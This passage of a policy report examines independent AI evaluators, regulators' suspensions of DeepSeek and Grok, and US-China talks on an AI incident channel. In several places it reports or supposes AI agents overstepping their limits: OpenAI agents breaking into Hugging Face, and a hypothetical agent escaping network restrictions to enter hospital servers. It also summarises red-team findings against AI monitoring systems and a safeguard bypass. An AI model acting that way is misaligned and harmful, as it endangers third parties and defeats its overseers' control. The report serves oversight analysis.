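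Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, objecting that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the research teams. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI's announcement supports part of the criticism. In a footnote, the company acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October.

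The agreements are useful, and no law required OpenAI to sign them, but they fall short of Altman's promise. The choice of subjects limits them at least as much as the access does. As thezvi notes, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a central purpose of Amodei's original proposal. Transluce comes closest, since it and OpenAI intend to follow the first six weeks with about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would see how test results influence decisions to release models.

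### Auditors under the White House Accord

OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six companies signed the one-page Accord on 29 September, committing to independent evaluation, but it doesn't explain how an evaluation should work.

The companies' meeting with officials on 3 December mainly added dates. Along with hiring an outside auditor, each company is to set up its own team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported. By then, they are also to announce a process for checking that models don't enter digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. They "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by 31 January 2027.

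A company could apparently meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor that never publishes anything, but this would satisfy few of the Forum's conditions. The board review is more promising because it could let auditors bypass the managers whose work they are criticising, provided the auditors are allowed to address the committee directly.

### Funding and capture

Evaluators have much more money than before. METR announced on 14 August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The figures are not strictly comparable, because commitments may be spread over several years, but the growth clearly exceeded METR's plans. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or roughly $15 million in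 all.

METR is still much smaller than the companies it evaluates. It has fewer than 50 full-time employees, while the leading developers employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about 70 times METR's new commitments. Goodfire declined, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it evaluates has a conflict of interest.

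METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It accepts access and free use of models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. With $71 million, METR could probably pay for the computing itself, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. Donations have therefore reduced METR's financial dependence on the companies, but not its more important dependence on them for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

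Companies can also weaken outside scrutiny by hiring the people who provide it. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) describes a stream of academics and policy experts joining AI companies. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in comparable fields. An evaluator who hopes for such a job has a reason to be polite about a possible employer, even if the evaluator's organisation takes no money from AI companies.

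Anthropic says that funding for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Some lawmakers also want the government to license evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would create licensed "independent verification organizations", and California has passed two laws to set up a framework for them and a state registry of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom helped to draft the federal bill, argues that evaluators dependent on AI companies for revenue would otherwise start "rubber-stamping". But a licence doesn't determine who picks or pays an evaluator, and companies that do both can still choose the most lenient licensed one.

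### Whether access makes evaluators lenient

Evaluators with access have published plenty of criticism. METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. Anthropic still gave METR the best terms any evaluator has. The UK AI Security Institute found a general way round the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April and said so publicly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). METR and Redwood's Hugging Face report was also unflattering.

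A pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system shows that evaluators may not be able to publish everything they find. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined the system between 21 July and 11 August and found several new weaknesses. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the terms of the pilot barred the evaluators from independently disclosing those redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

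So evaluators with access do report bad news, contrary to the simplest version of the charge. Access more plausibly reduces the detail they publish and influences how they express it. For example, METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI.

The published record can't rule out more serious problems. If an evaluator dropped a finding, or never asked a question because it expected a refusal, outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it. METR tests some models without their developers' involvement, including two from DeepSeek in early 2025, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Comparing those reports with its work for partners wouldn't show whether such omissions occur, because the models and the available evidence both differ.

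Even unbiased evaluators may be too trusting. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risks, it relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. It had to assume that many of the answers were given in good faith, and acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer determined to game the review. Embedded evaluators should be able to check more of what they are told, which is a good argument for closer access even if such access brings some pressure to be tactful.

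Much of the published criticism concerns technical flaws. A company can fix these and take credit for inviting the evaluators in, as OpenAI did when it said the monitoring test had helped strengthen its safeguards. A finding that managers had overruled a safety warning would test a company's tolerance for criticism more. METR could publish such a finding about Anthropic, because its terms there cover the company's practices. METR's current assignment at OpenAI is unlikely to produce one.

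Even a harsh and detailed report may not change what a company does. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes. Before GPT-5.5 went on sale, the UK institute likewise couldn't confirm that OpenAI's final safeguards for the model worked. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluation needs to come with other measures, such as an obligation to correct the failures evaluators find. None of the terms announced so far lets an evaluator delay a release.

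## Suspending a service while talks continue: DeepSeek and Grok

A regulator that can take a product off the market has more leverage than an embedded evaluator, and it can use that leverage without ending talks. South Korea suspended DeepSeek's chatbot in 2025 while talks continued, and Malaysia and Indonesia did the same with xAI's chatbot, Grok, in January 2026. All three countries restored access within eleven weeks. Italy also blocked DeepSeek, and the block was still in force a year later.

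### South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek

DeepSeek launched its chatbot in South Korea on 15 January 2025, with a privacy policy in Chinese and English but not Korean. It had no registered representative in the country, so the Personal Information Protection Commission had to email its first questions, as Christakis and Raj recount in *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026). The commission also analysed the service and found that it was sending data to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

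The commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service while it fixed the problems. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on 15 February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. The commission knew of no other country where the company had suspended its service voluntarily. The Chinese government responded by urging "relevant countries" not to politicise technology, The Korea Times (2025) reported.

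The suspension didn't interrupt the talks. DeepSeek appointed a domestic representative after receiving the commission's questions, and staff on both sides stayed in touch. On 27 March the commission's chair, Ko Hak-soo, told reporters that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important and had promised to try to comply with the law. The company blamed its privacy policy's shortcomings on a rushed global launch. The Asia Business Daily (2025) reported that Ko gave no date for the app's return because both sides first had to agree that the preparations were sufficient.

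DeepSeek made several changes before the commission published its findings. On 17 March it began letting users opt out of having their conversations used for training, and on 28 March it submitted a revised privacy policy. On 10 April it stopped sending users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. It also introduced age checks and fixed several security flaws.

The commission released its findings on 24 April. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported that DeepSeek might have improperly sent the data of 1.5 million people abroad. The data went to three companies in China and one in the United States. DeepSeek said it had needed to send the prompts to improve security and the user interface, but the commission saw no need to send their full text.

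Contact with DeepSeek helped the commission interpret what it had found. The commission's own analysis showed that data was going to ByteDance's servers, and DeepSeek then supplied documents about its overseas transfers. DeepSeek also explained a clause in its privacy policy that allowed it to collect users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms". The US state of Oregon had cited that clause in February when it blocked DeepSeek on government systems. DeepSeek said it had written the clause before deciding what data to collect and had never collected any keystroke data. This was the company's own account, but a government that only read the policy would not have received it.

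The commission's main demands were that DeepSeek find a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had already transferred and publish its privacy policy in Korean. It also advised the company to delete children's data and improve its security. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), the main demands were recommendations that would become an enforceable order if DeepSeek accepted them within ten days. DeepSeek would then have to report on its progress within 60 days, and the commission planned at least two follow-up reviews.

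DeepSeek resumed downloads on 28 April, 72 days after suspending them. Its new policy allowed Korean users to refuse overseas transfers. However, a commission official said the commission could not yet verify the deletion of prompts that Volcano Engine had already received, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Deletion is hard to prove because a company that erases one copy cannot show that no others exist. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2025), a policy tracker, lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, but this does not show whether the prompts were deleted.

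The suspension was also a weak safeguard while it lasted. People who already had the app could keep using it, and DeepSeek seems to have kept sending their prompts to Volcano Engine for another 54 days. The commission advised these users not to enter personal information, but it could not tell how many followed the advice.

### Italy's block and the rest of Europe

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. It asked what personal data the company collected, why and on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it.

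When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app was gone, but registered users could still reach the chatbot through its website. That day, its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante found that the company had failed to cooperate, properly explain its use of data or appoint a representative in the EU. It also opened an investigation and left any further decision until that investigation ended. Unlike the Korean commission, it did not list changes that would allow the service to return. Christakis and Raj report that the ban was still in force in late January 2026.

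Two days left little time to negotiate, but haste alone doesn't explain the outcome. The Garante had also blocked ChatGPT abruptly in March 2023, and OpenAI cooperated, changed its privacy notices and got the block lifted within weeks. OpenAI had a 20-day deadline to work towards, and it wanted to operate in Italy, while DeepSeek denied operating there. The Garante still fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for its early practices, a decision OpenAI appealed.

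DeepSeek eventually made some changes in Europe. It added a European section to its privacy policy on 14 February 2025, two weeks after the Italian order. On 28 May it appointed a firm in Vienna as its EU representative, a week after the Greek authority ordered it to do so. Pressure with little conversation can therefore produce some compliance, although in this case it took longer and did not get the Italian ban lifted.

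Christakis and Raj attribute DeepSeek's greater cooperation in South Korea to the Korean commission's record of tough enforcement, the structures there for holding the company to account, and the market's value to DeepSeek. They also suggest, more generously, that a small company facing investigations in many countries had to choose where to put its effort. Nobody can say how much the talks themselves contributed, because the comparison covers only one developer and a handful of regulators.

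In Germany, a regulator had to rely on Apple and Google to act against DeepSeek. On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to bring its data transfers into line with the GDPR, stop them, or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The notices weren't binding, so the companies could decide whether to block the app. Both still offered it in their German stores in January 2026.

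The legal argument behind the notices may also have been weak. The Berlin regulator relied on the GDPR's rules on transferring data out of the EU. Christakis argues that these rules don't apply when a foreign company collects data directly from European users, although other parts of the GDPR do. An app store that doubts a regulator's legal case has an easy reason not to act.

### The blocks on Grok

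People can use Grok inside X, Musk's social network. In early January 2026, users were using Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission sent X and xAI formal notices on 3 and 8 January that demanded effective technical safeguards and moderation. X replied on 7 and 9 January. According to SoyaCincau's *MCMC* (2026), the regulator found that the replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse.

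The regulator considered this inadequate because the risk came from the design of the tool. A victim can report an image only after someone has made it, and by then many people may have seen it. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later. DW reported that the Indonesian minister called such images a serious violation of human rights.

Malaysia said that access would remain restricted until X and xAI had effective safeguards, particularly for images of women and children. It remained open to talks "subject to demonstrable compliance with Malaysian law", according to TechNode Global (2026), and it appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings. Officials met representatives of X on 21 January. Two days later the regulator restored access because X had confirmed that the required measures were in place (Bernama, *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok*,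 2026). The regulator did not specify the measures, according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, so outsiders had no description of them to check X's assurance against.

Indonesia kept Grok blocked until 1 February and obtained written assurances. X said in a letter to the communications minister that it had introduced several layers of protection against misuse. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law, Komdigi Normalizes Grok* quotes a ministry official as saying that the restoration was conditional and that the ministry could evaluate it at any time. The ministry intended to keep testing Grok and could block it again. A written list of measures makes testing easier because the ministry can compare the list with what Grok does.

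Testing whether the safeguards work takes more than a few attempts. If Grok still complied with one forbidden request in 20, a tester who made ten requests would miss the problem about 60% of the time. Testers would need to try many wordings, in Malay and Indonesian as well as English, through every version of Grok that local users can reach, and repeat the tests whenever xAI changed the model. In most countries, they could not lawfully try to produce sexual images of children, so the most serious harm is the hardest to test for directly.

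### How a suspension strengthens talks

| | DeepSeek in South Korea | DeepSeek in Italy | Grok in Malaysia | Grok in Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 February 2025 | 30 January 2025 | 11 January 2026 | 10 January 2026 |
| Restriction | No new downloads | No processing of data from people in Italy | Access blocked | Access blocked |
| What the developer offered | Revised policies, an opt-out and age checks | A denial that EU law applied | Confirmation of new safeguards | Written commitments |
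| Follow-up | Progress report and at least two reviews | Open investigation | Warning of action over any breach | Continued testing |
| Access restored | 28 April 2025 | Not by late January 2026 | 23 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 |

A suspension gives a developer a reason not to drag out talks, because the developer loses users while they continue. Those losses have already begun when the two sides meet, so the regulator doesn't have to make a threat that the developer might not believe. DeepSeek's loss in South Korea was fairly small, since it lost only new users. The blocks on Grok cut off existing users too, and lasted 12 and 22 days. But the demands were also different, so the speed of the settlements can't be attributed to the harsher restriction alone.

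The regulator then needs somebody at the company who can answer questions and make commitments. DeepSeek entered South Korea and the EU without appointing a representative in either. Luxembourg's data protection authority said in February 2025 that the lack of an EU representative made it "difficult, if not impossible" for people to exercise their rights. In South Korea, the representative DeepSeek later appointed gave the commission a way to pursue details such as the keystroke clause, which would have been hard to settle through public statements.

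The company's contact also needs to know what the regulator wants. A company can carry out a demand to "publish the policy in Korean", and anyone can check whether it has. Malaysia's demand for "effective safeguards" was more open to interpretation. If a demand is vague, a company willing to comply can be left waiting indefinitely, or a regulator under pressure can accept very little and call it a success.

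Ideally, the regulator would check every change before restoring access, because the developer has less reason to hurry once the suspension ends. The Korean commission could check the revised policy and the new opt-out before downloads resumed, but it had to wait until later to check that old prompts had been deleted. This was a reasonable compromise if the commission was prepared to act on a failed check. A long suspension over a deletion that might never be provable would have given DeepSeek little reason to fix the other problems.

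A regulator can limit the damage from restoring access too early by making the restoration reversible. Indonesia attached conditions to Grok's return, and South Korea turned its recommendations into an enforceable order. If the company breaks its promises, the regulator can act on those terms instead of starting a new case.

### The European Commission's information requests

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can instead demand documents and other information from companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its power to fine these companies took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first binding requests that month.

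The Commission's AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before sending it a request for information. The request has to state its legal basis and purpose, what information the Commission wants and by when. A company that ignores it, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ultimately require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a company offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding, much as South Korea turned accepted recommendations into an order.

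The product stays on sale while the company prepares its reply, so the company faces a possible future fine instead of an immediate loss. This disrupts users less but gives the developer less reason to hurry before the deadline. But the Commission can ask about things that nobody could learn by using a chatbot, such as how a company trained its model or what its internal safety tests found. The public may learn little from the answers, because they go to the Commission and the Act protects trade secrets.

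The power depends on the company's need for the European market almost as much as a suspension does. The AI Act generally requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, which should at least give the Commission someone to contact. But a developer with no European assets could answer as DeepSeek answered Italy, and the Commission would then have to restrict the developer's access to the market.

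### Where market access runs out

The problems with DeepSeek's privacy policy and Grok's images were unusually easy to negotiate over because anyone could see them, and the companies could fix much of what was wrong without giving up the product. A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is harder to observe and may be part of what customers are paying for. Suspending a service also does nothing about danger inside the company. For example, most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model the public couldn't buy.

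Suspending a service puts pressure on a developer only if it wants that market. Downloads of DeepSeek rose by 960% in the nine months after it released its R1 model in January 2025, despite the investigations and government bans. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft research that put its market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, with 11–18% in parts of Africa. Its share in the West stayed low, so the restrictions may well have protected people there, but they gave DeepSeek little reason to change what it offered everyone else. Christakis and Raj add that keeping DeepSeek out of Europe may make Europeans more dependent on American companies.

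Suspending a service gives regulators even less leverage when the model's weights are open. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, suggested hosting DeepSeek's model on Indian servers after security checks, which would keep users' data out of China. Ko also encouraged Korean companies to use open-source models, which include DeepSeek's, while his commission was still keeping the company's app out of the stores. These positions are consistent because the commission was worried about where personal data went, and companies can control that by running the model on their own computers. But the downloaded model has the same weak resistance to jailbreaks, which suspending the app does not fix.

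The US Department of Energy went further in August 2025 and banned both DeepSeek's app and its downloadable models from all department-owned devices. The department can enforce the ban on its own staff without contacting DeepSeek, but the ban doesn't apply to anyone else who has the models, and it doesn't require DeepSeek to change anything.

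## US-China government talks alongside sanctions

The United States restricts what Chinese AI developers can buy and also holds talks with the government that regulates them. In 2026 three American agencies accused six of these developers of illicitly copying American models, and the Commerce Department tightened their access to chips. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times that year. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up an incident channel. Ten weeks later, neither had published any rules for the channel.

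### From the May summit to the September agreement

When Trump visited Beijing in May, the two sides discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded more certain at the time, promising a protocol for AI safety and saying the talks were going well because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026).

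On 8 September, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. An American developer can look for accounts that send a suspicious number of questions, but it can't see whether a rival trains a model on the answers.

Distillation can be a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a model trained on another's answers can acquire some of its abilities without the original developer's filters and monitoring. The agencies also said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which made the accusation more awkward for diplomats. China called it "groundless".

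Twelve days later, Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of Chinese economic policy, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that more sensitive subjects, such as distillation, could wait for later meetings.

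China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue and said it took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The arrangement saved time because Bessent and He already met often and could speak for their governments. But they deal mainly with tariffs, and a trade dispute could now delay a meeting about AI safety. If an agent ran out of control at night, other people would have to work out what it was doing.

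The presidents endorsed the plan during Xi's visit to Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. Both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026".

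The two governments' statements differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the leaders had agreed to adopt it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but the State Council's text still used "AI". The difference could cause practical problems if one side takes "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced models and the other expects warnings about any AI system.

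### The November exchange

People close to the Chinese negotiators said the two countries had little time in September, so they planned to discuss specifics in November. Their remarks appear in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The post suggested that the two sides first define a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if someone failed to report. It argued that reports are needed to build up a record of cases, which would show how the risks are changing.

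Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He also said the countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings. etnet's *【ＡＩ】美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制* (2026) reports that he also warned against "any illusions" about their differences and said competition would continue.

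Both agendas included incident warnings, but China's official summary did not mention testing before release. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. In its post, China also said it wanted more countries to have a voice. That would be hard to reconcile with Trump's statement at the November Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

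The US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The rules cover foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the meeting went ahead. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

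Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which was the most specific result of the talks. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, points out that no written statement from the talks included this. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes the agreement in two ways, referring first to "any military decisions" and then to launching a "major military operation". The second version would let an AI system choose targets once a person had approved the operation. Without a written text, neither government can hold the other to the stricter version.

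The promised dialogue was a separate meeting. On 21 November, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were working out the agenda and participants. As of 4 December, there appear to be no published reports that it took place or produced anything. The officials may have met privately or postponed the meeting. According to United Daily News, the two sides agreed in September to meet again in the fourth quarter, which would allow a delay into December. Trump and Xi also expect to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

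### What an incident channel needs

An agreement to warn each other is only a first step. Before the APEC summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents would warrant an alert or what either side should do after one. The table shows what was public on 4 December.

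| Requirement | Public position |
|---|---|
| Threshold for alerts | Bessent has spoken of "serious incidents"; no definition |
| Staffed contacts | Neither government has named an office |
| Authentication | No published method |
| Duty on companies to report upward | China requires reports of serious cybersecurity incidents; the United States has no general federal duty for AI incidents |
| Agreed response | None published |

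The governments may have agreed on more than this in private. Some secrecy would be sensible, since publishing the contact details could invite false alarms. But companies can't report the right incidents to their governments unless someone tells them the threshold.

The threshold for using the incident channel is hard to set. Before the September summit, Bessent mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's report on the channel (2026). Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash. Too high a threshold would rule out warnings in the early stages of a crisis, when they are most useful. But officials would soon ignore the alerts if the threshold were low enough to cover every incident.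 OpenAI alone notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents in 2026.

A workable rule might require an alert when an agent enters an important system in the other country without permission, or when its developer can't confirm that it has stopped. The rule wouldn't cover everything on Wu's list, but a company could apply it without first working out who was to blame.

**Staffed contacts** have to be available at any hour, understand technical evidence and have the authority to act. Previous direct lines between the two countries have been unreliable. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need to get used to talking before an emergency. Regular test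 messages would help, and would quickly show whether anyone answers.

**Authentication** matters because software can now imitate an official's voice or writing. The usual solution is a digital signature. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the recipient checks the code with a matching public key. The two governments could exchange public keys in person beforehand. The check fails if anyone has altered the message. A valid signature shows which office sent a warning, but not whether the warning is true.

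**A duty to report upward** gives the officials incident information to send. China already requires reports of serious cybersecurity incidents, but these may not include an accident that stays inside a company. American companies have more discretion. A California law passed in 2025 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, generally within 15 days, and that office would still need to pass the report to Washington. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that the state could act on cooperation with China before the federal government did.

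**An agreed response** would tell each side what to expect after a warning. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without one, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A basic protocol might require the recipient of a warning to acknowledge it within an hour and both sides to preserve their records. It might also commit the recipient to wait a few hours before retaliating, provided the intrusion had stopped.

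### A hypothetical alert

Suppose an AI agent that an American developer is training gets around its network restrictions on a Friday night. It finds a stolen password and uses it to enter the servers of a Chinese cloud company that runs systems for several hospitals.

The developer first has to notice the problem, which took OpenAI weeks in the Medicare case. A channel between governments would not shorten that delay, because no official in either country would know there was anything to report.

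Next, the developer has to decide whom to tell. It could contact the cloud company, but its lawyers may worry about export controls or about admitting a crime in China. If it goes to the US government, there is no published procedure for choosing between the Treasury, the Commerce Department and an intelligence agency. It may also wait for more facts, as OpenAI did.

The official who receives the report must decide whether it meets the threshold. Without an agreed definition, the official might reasonably hesitate to send an alert that would expose a weakness in an American model and could reveal how the agent got in. If the official sends it, the Chinese contact has to check where it came from, find out which company owns the servers and reach someone there who can cancel the password and save the records. The cloud company's findings would then have to go back through the same channel.

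In Australia, OpenAI took 12 weeks to send its email, and another day and a half passed before anyone noticed it. A well-staffed channel could have prevented only the second delay.

The alert could go even worse if the cloud company noticed the intrusion first. It would see American addresses breaking into hospital systems and report this to the Chinese authorities, who might use the channel to ask whether the United States was attacking. If the developer had told nobody, the American official would truthfully answer that the government knew nothing. A few hours later, Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to a leading American AI company with government contracts. The official would then appear to have lied, and using the channel would have increased suspicion.

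To avoid this, officials need to be able to question developers at short notice, and should say "we are checking" until they have an answer. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key element missing from the plan. The governments have agreed to talk, but in this example the companies have nearly all the useful information.

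### Zhipu AI on the Entity List

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, is a test case for how sanctions affect a developer's safety contacts. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to define intolerable levels of risk and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. The company said the decision had no factual basis.

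Zhipu still had no published framework in mid-2026. The listing may have contributed, since a company that Washington has just called a military threat has less reason to keep promises that Washington supported. But Zhipu might have fallen short even without being sanctioned. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also criticized Mistral, a French company that signed the same commitments and is not on the list, for not publishing a full framework.

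The Entity List requires exporters to get a licence before supplying a listed company such as Zhipu with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, but it doesn't forbid conversation. Information that is already public generally falls outside these rules, so an American researcher can discuss a published paper with Zhipu's staff. An unpublished method for strengthening a model's safeguards is riskier to share, because it might count as controlled technology. An American company that wanted to warn Zhipu about a dangerous flaw might therefore spend days consulting lawyers, or send a warning too vague to be useful.

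Chinese and foreign institutes kept testing Zhipu's models after the listing, and in 2026 the company itself disclosed some of its agents' misbehaviour. But the foreign testers didn't need Zhipu's help, and the Chinese testers weren't subject to American sanctions.

There appears to be no public account of regular safety meetings between Zhipu and the US government before January 2025, so outsiders cannot tell whether the listing ended any. The listing had no legal effect on talks with Britain and South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit. Sanctions seem not to have stopped Zhipu from disclosing some safety problems, but they probably made private technical help from Americans slower and more legally risky.

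Newer sanctions may have a greater effect. On 1 December, United Daily News reported, China's commerce ministry complained that the US Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups and investors over alleged theft of trade secrets. The ministry did not name the start-ups or investors. Treasury sanctions often forbid Americans to provide any services to the target, which could include safety testing. Bessent's department, the Treasury, also leads the AI talks, so it could have to authorise help for a company it had sanctioned.

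### Leverage and trust

Bessent claimed in May that an American lead makes talks possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly said in The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the lead gave him more room to approve talks. These claims explain why an American president might feel able to talk, but they don't show that China makes concessions because it is behind.

Supporters of sanctions can point out that the pressure has not stopped China from talking. He Lifeng met Bessent twelve days after the distillation accusation, and Xi met Trump three days after the new chip rules. China also accepted the idea of an incident channel within days of Bessent announcing the proposal.

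However, China had other reasons to attend. The September summit produced a $30 billion tariff-reduction arrangement, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Beijing might have tolerated the sanctions for these reasons, without letting them affect its approach to AI safety. No public evidence shows that any Chinese developer strengthened its safeguards to avoid or escape a sanction.

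The strongest evidence that sanctions damage trust comes from Chinese officials, who have an interest in saying so. In its 1 December statement, the commerce ministry said the chip rules and Treasury sanctions departed from the presidents' consensus. Chen told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" approach as the main problem, and that substance would come only after the two sides built trust. If the November dialogue was cancelled because of the chip rules, that would be better evidence that sanctions do harm, but neither government has said this happened.

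The two sides need less trust to warn each other of incidents than to share methods for testing models. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that a notification system doesn't require strategic trust because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. That seems right for a warning that an agent is attacking a hospital, since the recipient can check its own computers. To exchange test methods, each side has to believe that the other won't use them to build better weapons or conceal what it has learned. Sanctions are therefore likely to damage Bessent's plans for sharing test methods more than they damage the incident channel.

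To change a developer's behaviour, sanctions also need clear conditions for lifting them. When South Korea suspended downloads of DeepSeek, it told the company what to fix before the app could return. The United States has published no similar list of safety measures that would get a Chinese developer off the Entity List or restore its access to rented chips. Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so the restrictions appear designed to keep these developers behind, whatever their safety record.

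The United States could still offer to relax some restrictions in return for prompt incident reports or stronger safeguards, but the offer would have to include something Chinese companies want. Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, may not be enough. Bessent told CNBC in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips.

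## Unofficial dialogues and the people who convene them

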